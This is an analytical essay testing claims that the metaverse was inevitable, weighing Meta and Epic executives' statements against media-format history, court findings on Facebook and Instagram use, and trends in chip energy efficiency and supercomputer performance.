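# Was the Metaverse Inevitable? Corporate Claims and the Technical Trends Behind Them

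## Who said the metaverse was inevitable, and what they argued

The metaverse is a proposed successor to today's internet in which people would meet, work, play and shop in a lasting, shared network of 3D virtual worlds. Neal Stephenson coined the word in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash*. It reached the general public on October 28, 2021, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that his company, Facebook, would change its name to Meta.

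Zuckerberg and other executives presented the metaverse as the next stage of the internet, and some people in the industry called it inevitable. They argued that the internet had moved from text to photos to video, and that processors, connections and displays kept getting better, so a move into 3D should follow. That argument depends on whether improvements in components can predict how many people will buy a product and keep using it.

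### What the words mean

Virtual reality (VR) headsets replace the wearer's view with a computer-generated one. Augmented reality (AR) displays, usually in glasses, add computer images to the wearer's view of the real world. Developers of both hope to produce presence, the feeling of actually being in a virtual place or with another person there.

The metaverse has no settled definition. *Networking for the Metaverse* (2023), a survey of technical standards, lists several without choosing among them. John Riccitiello, then chief executive of the game-software company Unity, described a new generation of the internet that always runs in real time and is mostly three-dimensional, interactive, social and lasting. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, described a unified ecosystem of virtual worlds that rests on interoperable systems and offers immersive experiences. Like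 Riccitiello, the novelist Neal Stephenson did not mention a headset when Ball (2024) asked him for a definition in *Interviewing Epic Games Founder/CEO Tim Sweeney and Author/Entrepreneur Neal Stephenson*. He described a massively multiplayer online universe with a sense of space, which all users perceive in the same way and no single entity controls.

In *Ways to think about a metaverse*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2022) distinguished a narrow and a broad meaning of the word "metaverse". In the narrow sense, which Evans took to be Meta's thesis, some combination of VR and AR becomes the next universal device after the smartphone, and billions of people use it as their main or only computer. In the broad sense, a whole new internet appears, with 3D content layered onto the real world, games as a much larger part of daily life, and digital clothes and characters that move from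 one world to another. Evans thought the word had absorbed so many ideas that it conveyed almost nothing unless the speaker explained it. The Canadian government report *Metaverses* (Policy Horizons Canada, 2024) added the possibility of several separate, loosely connected metaverses, each controlled by a platform, a company, a community or a state.

Predictions about the metaverse depend heavily on how it is defined. By Stephenson's definition it has arguably begun, because hundreds of millions of people already play in shared 3D worlds on phones and ordinary screens. Under the narrow definition, it depends on people adopting a device that most do not own.

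### The claims and their strength

Zuckerberg made the case for the metaverse in an open letter, Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021). When he started Facebook, he wrote, people mostly typed text on websites. Phones with cameras then made the internet more visual, and faster connections made video a richer way to share experiences. He wrote that "this isn't the end of the line" and that the next platform would be "an embodied internet where you're in the experience, not just looking at it." He predicted this shift without hedging, though he never used the word "inevitable" in the letter. He only hoped that within a decade the metaverse would reach a billion people and host hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce.

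The interviewer, rather than Zuckerberg, used the word "inevitable" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Mark Zuckerberg about the Metaverse*, which the business newsletter conducted two days before the announcement. The interviewer asked whether Facebook was building something inevitable or needed the metaverse to exist so that it could grow independently of Apple. Zuckerberg replied that he had often expected someone else to build an obvious thing and then watched nobody do it. He wanted VR and AR built in a way that advanced human connection, and he was not sure that this would happen, or happen as quickly or in the same way, without his company's investment. He was more confident elsewhere in the conversation. He saw "a clear arc of technology" from text through photos to video, though he noted that text had not gone away. He guessed that VR devices would start to be clearly better than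 laptops for almost every use by the end of the decade, or even by its middle. His company could not yet build AR glasses in the form he wanted.

Gorichanaz (2022), in *Being at Home in the Metaverse*, found that inevitability was a leading theme in Zuckerberg's public statements. Gorichanaz sorted the content of 25 statements, from Facebook posts to keynote transcripts, dated July 22 to December 16, 2021, into six themes. In the first, Zuckerberg described the metaverse as the natural next step for an internet that had grown richer with processing power, bandwidth and better displays. "Inevitable" is Gorichanaz's label for this reasoning, and the finding gives little indication of how often Zuckerberg used the word. Zuckerberg was still arguing from this progression in 2026.

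Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, went further. In *Making the metaverse* (May 2022), he repeated the sequence almost word for word and concluded that "in this progression, the metaverse is a logical evolution." LBC's *Sir Nick Clegg says the metaverse is coming 'one way or another'* (2022) reports that he expected it to become mainstream by some route. He was careful about dates, and UKTN's *Meta's Nick Clegg* (2022) quotes him as saying that many of the products would be fully realized only in 10 to 15 years, "if not longer." On the World Economic Forum's podcast at Davos that month, he called the metaverse a "natural extrapolation" of the move from text to photographs to video, and said it would come into being "regardless of whether we as a company are pinning our colours to it." That last claim fits poorly with Zuckerberg's answer seven months earlier, perhaps because Clegg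 was reassuring listeners that Meta would not own the metaverse, while Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta should spend so much on it.

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, meant something else by "metaverse" and did not think anyone would need VR or AR glasses to take part. Epic makes the online game Fortnite and the Unreal Engine, software for building 3D scenes. Bloomberg's *Metaverse Is a Multitrillion-Dollar Opportunity, Epic CEO Says* (2021) reports that Sweeney told a conference in Seoul in November 2021 that the metaverse had "the potential" to become a multitrillion-dollar part of the world economy over the coming decades. Later, in the June 2024 interview with Ball, he said that what was emerging was "to some extent, inevitable."

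Sweeney argued from the history of games. People built video games soon after they had microelectronics, and games became multiplayer when the internet arrived. Around 1985 he had played a text-only dungeon game that a dozen people could join over a modem, and he concluded then that social games would be the future. The technology took decades to catch up, but by 2024 he could point to about 800 million people a month in Fortnite, Roblox and similar worlds. He agreed that consumers had rejected a metaverse in which people put on headsets to go to the office, and he thought that vision had never stood a chance. The well-supported part of his claim is that gaming will keep becoming more social and connected, as it was already doing. He also predicted a point where "everybody's there," but offered little support for that beyond the trend itself.

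The most direct statement came from the consulting firm Deloitte, whose article *Being human in a digital world* (Kulasooriya, Khoo and Tan, 2023) has a section headed "A more immersive, instantaneous, and intelligent internet is inevitable." The article gave two reasons. The first, "generational gravity," was that young people were spending more time in virtual worlds (Roblox had 50.4 million daily users) and would expect the same at work and in the rest of life by 2030. The second, "technological gravity," was money, including the $10 billion that Meta spent on the metaverse in 2021.

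Neither reason is enough to establish the conclusion. Children who play Roblox may go on to work in virtual worlds as adults, or they may lose interest, and the number of current players doesn't show which will happen. Investment reflects what investors expect, and they can stop investing. Kulasooriya and colleagues also treated the metaverse and AI as one subject, so some of their evidence, such as ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, supports the "intelligent" part of the heading but is irrelevant to the "immersive" part.

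### Forecasts, inevitability and technological determinism

A forecast includes a probability and a date, so anyone can check it when the date arrives. An inevitability claim is that an outcome will happen whatever people choose. It often has no date, in which case no delay counts against it. Few of the statements above fit either definition cleanly. Zuckerberg gave a number and a deadline, a billion people within a decade, but he expressed it as a hope and gave no probability. Clegg's "if not longer" removes the upper end of his range, so he would not be proved wrong if the metaverse had failed to appear by 2037. Sweeney's "to some extent" makes it hard to tell exactly what he was claiming.

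The stronger statements reflect an old idea, technological determinism. *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman 1999), the opening chapter of a collection on the social shaping of technology, described it as the view that technologies change, either because science advances or by a logic of their own, and then have effects on society. MacKenzie and Wajcman treated the claim about how technology changes separately from the claim that it causes social change. They found the second claim partly true and rejected only its "hard" version, in which a given technology produces a given social result. Their example is the historian Lynn White's claim that the stirrup gave rise to feudalism by making mounted combat effective. The Franks had stirrups and became feudal, but Anglo-Saxon England also had stirrups and did not become feudal before the Norman Conquest. Other conditions must therefore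 have mattered too, among them the decline of trade and the possibility of seizing land for knights.

As a theory of technology, determinism holds that technical change happens independently of society and affects it from outside. MacKenzie and Wajcman rejected this half of determinism more firmly than the other, partly because of its effect on politics, since people who believe it ask how to adapt to a technology and stop asking how to shape it.

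Clegg thought the metaverse was coming one way or another, but he also wrote that "there is nothing deterministic in the way a technology impacts society." These statements are compatible because the first is about whether the technology arrives and the second is about its effects, which he thought would depend on whether people used it well or badly and could be influenced by rules. Kulasooriya and colleagues made the same distinction when they wrote that an immersive internet is inevitable "but a human-centered one is not." They all invited the public to debate how the metaverse should work, but not whether it should, or would, exist.

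The closest scholarly precedent for the claim that the metaverse was bound to arrive dates from 1922. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, as MacKenzie and Wajcman recount, argued that an invention must occur once its component technologies exist: "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Their best evidence was the many inventions that several people had made independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman replied that inventions that seem identical often turn out to differ in important ways. Even if Ogburn and Thomas were right, their argument shows only that someone will build the invention, while the executives were predicting how many people would use it.

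A claim of inevitability can also help make itself true. Gorichanaz borrowed the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of a social imaginary, a shared picture of social life that influential people spread and others then act on. Zuckerberg was fairly open about this with Stratechery, saying that the film accompanying the renaming was partly meant to show developers, recruits and business partners where the company was going. If enough of them believed him and came along, the prediction was more likely to come true, but they could also refuse.

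### The argument in steps

Without the individual wording, Zuckerberg's and Clegg's reasoning comes to this trajectory argument, an inference from the past direction of a technology to its next stage:

1. Online media have moved toward richer formats, from text to photos to video.
2. Each move came when technology allowed it. Camera phones brought photos, and faster connections brought video.
3. The technology for the next move, into immersive 3D, is improving.
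4. So the next move will come.

Chip companies supplied much of the material for step 3. Intel said the metaverse would require a thousandfold increase in computing, and Nvidia made a promise with a five-year horizon.

Steps 1 to 3 could all be true and step 4 still be false. The argument also needs a premise that its proponents rarely stated, that technology is all that is missing, so people will take up the devices once they are good enough. Step 2 does not establish this. Video had to wait for faster connections, which shows that they were necessary. To show that better technology is sufficient, one would also have to look at cases where it arrived and most people did not adopt it, and a sequence of successes leaves those out.

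Evans gave games consoles as such a case. They have improved for about 40 years, but the number in use worldwide was flat at around 175 million when he wrote in 2022. "Making a device better does not necessarily make it universal," he wrote. He did not think this settled the matter, because VR in 2022 reminded him of the mobile phone of the early 2000s, which also had poor screens and slow connections. Almost nobody then foresaw that everyone would use the mobile internet and that it would replace the PC at the center of consumer technology. Foreseeing this required predicting both how much the devices would improve and what people would do with them. A roadmap for displays and chips helps only with the first prediction. The dispute is therefore largely about whether headsets are more like phones or consoles, and Evans thought nobody could know in advance.

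Meta's own executives acknowledged obstacles that better hardware would not remove. Stratechery's interviewer observed that the smartphone replaced a phone people already carried, whereas with a headset they would have to learn something new. Zuckerberg agreed that the change was bigger than the one from phones to smartphones. Clegg (2022), in *Ensuring an Open and Interoperable Metaverse*, wrote that people would have to feel safe before they wanted to use metaverse technologies, and that without common standards the metaverse would split into silos.

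Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the argument. The history of media formats tests steps 1 and 2, including whether media have in fact become "richer"; Evans thought one could as easily describe the path from the PC to the smartphone as a move toward less immersion. Measurements of chips, networks and displays test only step 3, however fast the improvement. The unstated premise is harder to test. Experiments test part of it by finding out whether people who work, learn or meet in a headset do better or prefer it, and sales and usage figures show what people chose at the quality and price on offer. Expert surveys and market forecasts are opinions about step 4, useful only to the extent that the forecasters know something besides the trend. The record of earlier forecasts tests the inference as a whole, because it shows how often similar predictions of mass adoption based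 on improving components came true. Sweeney's version does not depend on headsets, so it needs a different test, which is whether the people who already gather in 3D games go on to do much else there.

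## The sequence from text to photos to video

Steps 1 and 2 of the trajectory argument are claims about history. Zuckerberg reasoned by analogy that because better technology had twice brought a new format, further improvement should bring another. The analogy holds only if technology caused the earlier changes and the next change resembles them in the ways that mattered.

### What brought photos and video

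The best evidence on the causes comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, accused Meta of monopolizing social networking. After a trial of more than six weeks, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta. His opinion includes a short history of how people's use of Facebook and Instagram changed.

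For photos, the history fits Zuckerberg's account. Instagram launched in 2010 as a tool for editing pictures and posting them to followers, just as smartphones were spreading. The share of Americans who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. An app like this needed phones with cameras, but it is harder to tell how much of the change the cameras explain, because Zuckerberg's letter gave no figures for this step.

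There is much more evidence about video. Boasberg found that Americans now spend most of their time on both Facebook and Instagram watching videos. He agreed with Zuckerberg that mobile networks mattered. Faster data ended the constant freezing and buffering, and cheaper data, which Zuckerberg doesn't mention, let people watch away from Wi-Fi. But Boasberg listed five other causes. Smartphones became nearly universal. AI systems learned to pick videos a given person would enjoy from millions made by strangers. Friend lists went stale as people lost touch with those on them. TikTok, whose app relied on such recommendations, arrived in the United States in 2018, and Meta copied it with Reels, its own short videos, on Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. Finally, people grew reluctant to post in public, so the apps had fewer friends' posts to show.

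Zuckerberg told investors in 2022 that mobile networks had "gotten really good." Yet between early 2023 and January 2025, the share of Americans' Facebook time that went to Reels more than doubled, and on Instagram it more than tripled. Because networks were already good enough in 2022, they cannot explain most of that rise. Better recommendations, competition with TikTok and Meta's decision to put Reels in every part of Instagram explain it better. Recommendations were still having this effect in 2026. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta credited changes in how it ranks videos with raising the time people spent on Instagram Reels by more than 4% in one quarter.

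Many of the figures come from Meta's own exhibits, and Meta had good reason to stress how far video had taken over because it wanted the court to see it as a rival of TikTok and YouTube. But the figures measure actual use, and Boasberg relied on them after the FTC's lawyers had a chance to challenge them. On this evidence, faster networks were necessary for video but were one of several causes, and some of the others had little to do with hardware.

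### The "all video" forecast of 2016

Facebook had already used a trend in formats to predict its own future. At a London conference in June 2016, Nicola Mendelsohn, its vice president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, was asked what the service would look like in five years. *Why Facebook Could Be 'All Video' in 5 Years* (Zillman, 2016) reports her answer that it would "definitely" be mobile and "probably" be "all video." She cited a rise in daily video views from 1 billion to 8 billion in a year and a decline in text posts. Nieman Lab (2016) quotes her as saying that pictures were also increasing massively, which does not fit easily with an all-video future. The London Economic reported her further prediction that Facebook would "certainly be more immersive" and that 360-degree video, which lets the viewer look around in every direction, would "feel very common."

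Some journalists took this as a forecast about writing, as in Quartz's headline *Facebook is predicting the end of the written word*. The kottke.org post *Facebook is wrong, text is deathless* objected, but conceded that the remark was "a throwaway line in a longer talk." That is a fair caution about an answer to a conference question, but Mendelsohn gave a date and a rough probability, which is more than most of the metaverse claims offer.

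The five years in Mendelsohn's prediction ended in June 2021. Ten months later, in Meta's *First Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022), Zuckerberg told investors that video made up 50% of the time people spent on Facebook. People still saw text posts, links, group posts and reshares, as well as photos on Instagram. Mendelsohn was right that video would grow but badly overestimated how far it would replace other formats. Video's share would probably have been smaller if measured by the number of posts people saw, since one clip can take as long to watch as a dozen short posts take to read.

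The forecast was wrong, and the reasons matter for the metaverse. Mendelsohn had one year of eightfold growth to go on, but a new format that starts small can grow very fast at first, and that growth doesn't show where it will level off. Some of the growth also came from Facebook's own decisions rather than from demand alone. Marketing Dive noted at the time that the company had changed its algorithm to favor video in users' feeds and had added live streaming.

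### Older formats kept growing

Facebook could have become all video only if video had replaced text and photos. Zuckerberg does not think new formats replace old ones. In January 2026, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told an analyst that video would keep growing, "just like photos and text in many ways, continue to grow." Meta's figures for 2026 mostly support his view, although none measures text alone.

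In 2023, two years after Mendelsohn's deadline, Meta launched Threads, an app for short, mostly written posts. By July 2026 it had passed 500 million monthly users, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). In October Zuckerberg said it had overtaken X, formerly Twitter, but he gave no number. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X* that X's owner has reported about 550 million users without defining the term, so the two counts are hard to compare.

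The total amount of reading and writing of short posts matters more here than which app is ahead. Ehsan cites outside estimates of daily mobile users for October 2025 that put Threads at 128.2 million, up 48%, and X at 124.7 million, down 16%. Those percentages imply that the two apps' combined total rose from about 235 million to about 253 million, or roughly 8%, with X's loss offsetting more than half of Threads' gain. These totals count anyone who uses both apps twice and leave out X's large web audience. Text posting seems to have grown, but by much less than Threads did.

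WhatsApp set a record of 30 million messages per second during the World Cup final in July 2026. That was a momentary peak, and because WhatsApp messages can include photos, voice recordings and video, it is only partly a record for text. Hutchinson reported that time per Instagram user also reached a new high that autumn, with strong growth in both Reels and the main feed. The main feed mixes photos with videos, so its growth is weak evidence of growth in photo use.

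Messaging has grown alongside video, partly because of it. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2022, Meta (2022) said that most people find something interesting in their feeds, message it to friends and discuss it there. Boasberg found the same pattern among Americans, who have become far less likely to post publicly and mostly share through private messages. The sequence from text to photos to video is therefore a reasonable description of what people watch but a poor one of how they talk to each other, because much of that conversation has moved from a public feed of pictures and updates into group chats.

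Zuckerberg did not distinguish between watching and talking when he said in January 2026 that people always want to "express themselves and experience the world" in the richest format they can. The data support his claim for watching, but give it little support for talking. This matters because his 2021 letter was largely about talking, and called feeling truly present with another person "the ultimate dream of social technology."

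The shift from phone calls to text messages runs opposite to the sequence from text to photos to video. Many people now text where they would once have phoned, even though a text lacks a call's tone of voice, hesitation and laughter. Media richness theory, which ranks media by how many such cues they carry, would rank this as a step down. Few telephone customers wanted AT&T's Picturephone, which added video to calls. Boasberg's explanation for group chats is that people often preferred texting a few close friends to broadcasting updates to a thousand acquaintances, a preference about audience that has little to do with richness. A text can also wait until the reader has time, and nobody nearby can overhear it.

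### From two steps to a third

There have been only two changes of format, from text to photos and from photos to video, and two successes establish little about the next one. Suppose that each new, richer format either wins mass use or fails, always with the same unknown probability, and that every value of that probability is considered equally likely before any cases are seen. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds, after *s* successes in *n* attempts, as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Two successes in two attempts give 3/4, which makes another success likely but far from inevitable.

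Even 3/4 is too high, because the list leaves out failures. In 2016 Mendelsohn was certain that Facebook would become more immersive, and her example was 360-degree video. That format stayed niche, and Zuckerberg leaves it out of his sequence. Adding this one failure lowers the estimate to 3/5. In April 2022 Zuckerberg called short video the latest shift in media, but short video is no more immersive than long video. It differs in being shorter and in being chosen by a recommendation system.

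The exact figures matter less than the underlying assumption that the attempts are alike. The next step differs from the earlier ones in two important ways.

People had already shown that they wanted photos and video, having taken snapshots and watched television for decades before Facebook existed. The internet offered text first because text needed the least capacity, and it added pictures and video as networks and devices allowed. Since the demand was already there, technology may have been the main thing missing. Immersive virtual worlds have no such history. The nearest thing is 3D games, which have a huge audience, but their popularity supports Sweeney's prediction about games on ordinary screens much better than a prediction about headsets.

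The other difference is that people didn't have to buy a device specifically for photos or video. They bought camera phones because they wanted phones, and the camera came with them. Video then needed only a better connection to the phones they already carried. Headset buyers have to decide, before they have much experience of the format, that it is worth several hundred dollars and wearing a device on their face. Stratechery's interviewer raised much the same concern with Zuckerberg in 2021.

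### The same premises in 2026

In January 2026 Zuckerberg repeated this history in almost the same words, including the remark that video was "not the end of the line," but he drew a different conclusion from it.

In 2021, Meta expected people to enter the next platform through VR headsets and AR glasses, with phones and computers providing access from existing platforms. By 2026, Zuckerberg was predicting an "explosion of new media formats" made possible by advances in AI. He imagined people typing a prompt to make a small world or game and posting it to a feed where friends could jump straight in, or tapping on any video and stepping into it. The formats would include both 3D and 2D. Horizon, the social platform of virtual worlds that Meta had developed mainly for its headsets, would supply the 3D kind and reach hundreds of millions or billions of people "through mobile." Meta planned to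 put most of the investment by Reality Labs, its hardware division, into glasses and wearables, and to make VR a profitable business of its own.

He called glasses the "ultimate incarnation" of this vision. He said they would see and hear what the wearer sees and hears, talk, and help throughout the day, and could "even" show information. In July 2026 he praised them for assisting people "without pulling you away from the moment." That is nearly the opposite of the quality he called defining in 2021, the feeling of being somewhere else. The 2021 letter did already mention AR glasses as a way to stay present in the physical world, but they were one device among several then and are the main one now.

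The internet did move from text to photos to video, roughly for the reasons Zuckerberg gave, but that history does not determine what comes next. The same history was used to support a headset-based social world in 2021 and AI-made games on phones in 2026. The conclusion changed because of progress in AI and presumably also five years of experience with selling headsets. Those are sensible reasons to change one's mind, but the change is hard to reconcile with inevitability. If the history of media had made the metaverse inevitable, the same conclusion should still have followed after five more years.

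The technology that had to improve also changed. The 2021 vision depended on headsets and glasses good enough to create a sense of presence, but Zuckerberg said in 2026 that the new formats are possible only because of AI. By his later account, tracking headset parts since 2021 would not have shown when the next step would come.

### Glasses and smartphones

In a second analogy, Zuckerberg compared the moment for glasses to the arrival of smartphones, when he said it was "clearly only a matter of time" before they replaced flip phones. Billions of people wear glasses or contact lenses, and sales of Meta's glasses had more than tripled in 2025. He found it hard to imagine that in several years most glasses would not be AI glasses.

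This is a better analogy than the one between headsets and earlier media formats, because it answers the objection about the device. Smartphones replaced something people already carried, and AI glasses would replace something many people already wear. But the smartphone's success looks obvious mainly in retrospect. A smartphone also did everything a flip phone did, whereas AI glasses have to correct vision, feel light and look good while carrying electronics and a battery. Many contact lens wearers have chosen not to wear glasses at all. The timetable is also demanding. In 2011, four years after the first iPhone, about a third of Americans owned a smartphone, so AI glasses would have to spread at roughly the same pace to become the majority in several years.

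Even mass adoption of AI glasses would do little to support the original claim, because someone who asks an assistant a question through glasses is not in a lasting, shared network of 3D worlds. It would show that Zuckerberg had picked a popular device, and it might give Meta a way to offer the metaverse later, but the glasses could also succeed without it.

### Right direction, wrong device

A defender of Zuckerberg could accept most of this and still argue that he was right about the direction but chose the wrong device. Mendelsohn's forecast gives that view some support, since video did become the largest use of Facebook, though never the only one. Zuckerberg's letter never limited the metaverse to headsets, and by April 2022 he was planning a web version of Horizon that needed no headset. Hundreds of millions of people already meet in 3D games. His own deadline for reaching a billion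 people, 2031, has not passed, and Fortune (2022) quotes him as expecting a "very exciting 2030s," when the new platform would be better established.

The reply is partly right, and its point about dates is fair. But it defends the forecast by making it a much weaker claim. In Evans's narrow sense, the metaverse was a claim about a device. Without the device, the forecast is only that people will spend more time with interactive media. That is plausible, but many people who never believed in the metaverse would agree with it.

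The reply also needs a way to tell whether the predicted direction is right. Zuckerberg speaks of formats that are "more immersive and interactive," but a format can be more of one and less of the other. A simple 2D game that someone makes from a prompt is more interactive than a film and probably less immersive. If a game in a feed, a virtual world in a headset and a pair of talking glasses all count as the next step, it is hard to think of a popular new product that would count against the prediction.

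Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020, and by April 2022 they took up more than 20% of the time people spent there. If worlds and games that people make with AI reach a similar share within two years of a wide release, that would be good evidence that the sequence is continuing past video, whatever device people use. If they stay at a few percent while ordinary video and messaging keep growing, the sequence will have stopped at video, at least for now.

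## Growth in processing power

Processors have improved exponentially since the 1950s, which is good support for step 3 of the trajectory argument, that the technology for immersive worlds keeps improving. Intel relied on that record in 2021. One of its executives also gave a figure for how much more chips had to improve, which makes it possible to estimate how long that would take.

### What a virtual world has to compute

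A phone playing a film only decodes pictures made in advance, but a headset has to draw each picture from scratch because no one can know where the wearer will look next. *Exploring Extended Reality with ILLIXR* (Huzaifa, Desai et al., 2020) presents an open-source version of the software that runs inside a headset. One part reads the cameras and motion sensors, works out the position of the wearer's head, follows the eyes and builds a 3D model of the room. Another takes the scene that a game has drawn, shifts it to match the latest head position and corrects for distortion by the lenses. A third places sounds around the listener. The headset has to run the game as well.

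A VR system must draw a separate picture for each eye, and at 90 refreshes a second it has about 11 milliseconds to draw both. The HTC Vive Pro, a VR headset of that period, had 4.6 million pixels and refreshed them 90 times a second, or about 410 million pixels a second. Huzaifa and colleagues put the ideal at roughly 200 million pixels and 90 to 144 refreshes a second, which comes to between 18 and 29 billion pixels a second. Reaching that ideal would require drawing some 43 to 70 times as many pixels a second, and more realistic lighting or faces would add further work.

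Each additional person in a virtual scene adds to the headset's load. *Avatar Fusion Karaoke* (2023) reports that, with avatars of about 30,000 polygons each, the frame rate began to fall at 11 avatars on Meta's Quest 1 headset and at about 22 on the Quest 2, which is enough for a meeting but not for a concert. Network traffic also increases. In two meeting apps, Workrooms and AltspaceVR, the data each headset received rose almost linearly with the number of people, according to *Will Metaverse be NextG Internet?* (2022). Doubling the attendance therefore roughly quadruples the total traffic for the room.

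### Intel's thousandfold estimate

*Powering the Metaverse*, a December 2021 editorial on Intel's website, argued that existing computers were nowhere near good enough for the metaverse. Its author, Raja Koduri, ran Intel's graphics and accelerated computing business. He asked readers to imagine two people meeting in an entirely virtual place, with convincing clothing, hair and skin drawn in real time from sensor data, and then hundreds of millions of people doing the same at once. He wrote that this would take "a 1,000-times increase in computational efficiency from today's state of the art." He showed no calculation, so the figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

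He told Quartz the same month that the gain had to come at the same or lower energy use. That rules out buying a thousand times as many chips, so the thousandfold increase has to come from doing more work with each joule.

Koduri described the metaverse as a convergence of digital experiences "fueled by Moore's Law," the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so a new chip could do more work than the old one on the same number of watts. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, but the power each one used no longer fell in proportion to its size.

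Koduri did not think Moore's law would be enough. He told Quartz that he expected it to deliver an eightfold to tenfold gain in five years. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would take 15 to 17 years. Reaching it in five would require a further 100-fold to 125-fold gain from algorithms and new chip designs, which he thought would have to "play a big role."

### How fast efficiency is improving

A thousandfold gain in efficiency requires about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). That would take about 20 years if efficiency doubles every 2 years, 25 years if it doubles every 2.5 years, and 30 years if it doubles every 3 years. Counting from the end of 2021, the gain would be reached in 2041, 2046 or 2051.

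According to *Sustainable Computing* (2022), Jonathan Koomey found that the energy efficiency of computing doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1950s to 2010, a trend now called Koomey's law. In a revised analysis, the doubling time since 2000 was 2.6 years, partly because Dennard scaling had ended.

Recent figures for AI chips fall in the same range as that slower rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave a doubling time of 2 years. Epoch AI's newer overview, *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), repeats the 40% figure but says efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, although growth of 40% a year would double it in 2.1 years. The overview also reports that Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies a doubling every 2.5 years.

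The energy efficiency of the leading supercomputers has barely improved since late 2024. The TOP500 project ranks the world's most powerful machines, and its companion list, the Green500, ranks them by efficiency. The most efficient machine performed 26.2 billion operations a second per watt in TOP500's *November 2020* (2020). According to TOP500's *June 2025* (2025), the record reached 72.73 billion in November 2024 and still stood the following June. By June 2026 it was 73.28 billion, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Efficiency therefore doubled about every 2.7 years between 2020 and 2024, then rose by less than 1% over the next year and a half. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), which covers earlier lists, also found that supercomputers lagged behind Koomey's law and that the latest lists it examined showed no significant improvement. The stall is probably due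 in part to chipmakers' focus on AI, which uses less precise arithmetic than the supercomputer test.

| Trend in efficiency | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Koduri's estimate for Moore's law, from Quartz | 1.5 to 1.7 years | 15 to 17 years |
| Koomey's law, 1950s to 2010, from *Sustainable Computing* | 1.57 years | 16 years |
| Revised rate since 2000, from *Sustainable Computing* | 2.6 years | 26 years |
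| AI chips, from Epoch AI | 2.1 to 2.7 years | 21 to 27 years |
| Most efficient supercomputer, November 2020 to June 2026, from TOP500 | 3.8 years | 37 years |

Other trends look much faster. Epoch AI reports that the AI computing capacity manufacturers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, a pace that would give a thousandfold increase in seven and a half years. But much of that growth comes from making and running more chips, which Koduri's energy condition excludes, and a wearable device can't hold a thousand chips. The speed of a single chip is also a poor guide, because a chip can become faster by drawing more power. Rahman measured speed alone in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. The efficiency rates are the right ones for the thousandfold claim, and a doubling time of about 2.5 years puts the gain in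 the mid-2040s. None of these figures comes from the small chips inside headsets, which may improve faster or slower.

Even that date assumes the trend continues for ten more doublings. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the trend is already flattening as the best systems approach a floor for conventional chips, which researchers usually put at around 100 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per operation. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, which works out to about 700 femtojoules each. With a floor of 100 femtojoules, only a sevenfold gain remained, and a thousandfold gain would have required less than one femtojoule per operation. The floor is a rough estimate, and less precise arithmetic uses less energy per operation, but Epoch AI judges that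 most of the easy gains from lower precision are gone. If the floor is even approximately right, conventional hardware will never deliver the thousandfold gain, and most of it will have to come from software or a new kind of chip.

### Zettascale in five years

Koduri also wrote that Intel's planned products would "move us toward zettascale computing in the next five years." Zettascale means 10^21 operations a second, a thousand times exascale. That wording committed Intel to very little, but Koduri was more definite three months later. In *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri* (Cutress, 2022), the interviewer asked whether zettascale meant one machine performing a full zettaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, the precise kind that scientists use. "Short answer, yes," Koduri replied. Intel was aiming for around 2027.

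He had broken the expected gain into four parts, which Cutress read back to him: 16-fold from chip architecture, 2-fold from power and cooling, 3-fold from moving data more efficiently and 5-fold from manufacturing. These multiply to 480. Intel's Aurora supercomputer, then under construction, was supposed to exceed two exaflops, so a machine 480 times as fast would come close to a zettaflop.

The five years have now passed. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the leader in November 2026 reached 2.198 exaflops, or about 1/455 of a zettaflop. The 500 machines on the list total 19.57 exaflops, about 2% of a zettaflop, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Aurora scored 1.012 exaflops. Intel's target year has not begun, but a 455-fold increase during that year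 is not a serious possibility.

Supercomputers have also fallen behind the ordinary trend. Cutress pointed out to Koduri that the TOP500's own charts extrapolated to a machine of only about 10 exaflops by 2027. With a year to go, even that cautious forecast is more than four times the speed of the fastest machine. Only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest in its history.

This result is more informative about forecasting than about the metaverse, because a virtual world does not need one giant machine. Different groups of people can meet on different computers, and drawing an avatar does not require 64-bit arithmetic. The world's computers together passed a zettaflop some time ago, if lower-precision arithmetic counts. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Together, those chips would reach a zettaflop even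 if each ran at only a twentieth of the H100's speed at 16-bit precision. Companies bought this computing power for AI.

### A petaflop within a millisecond

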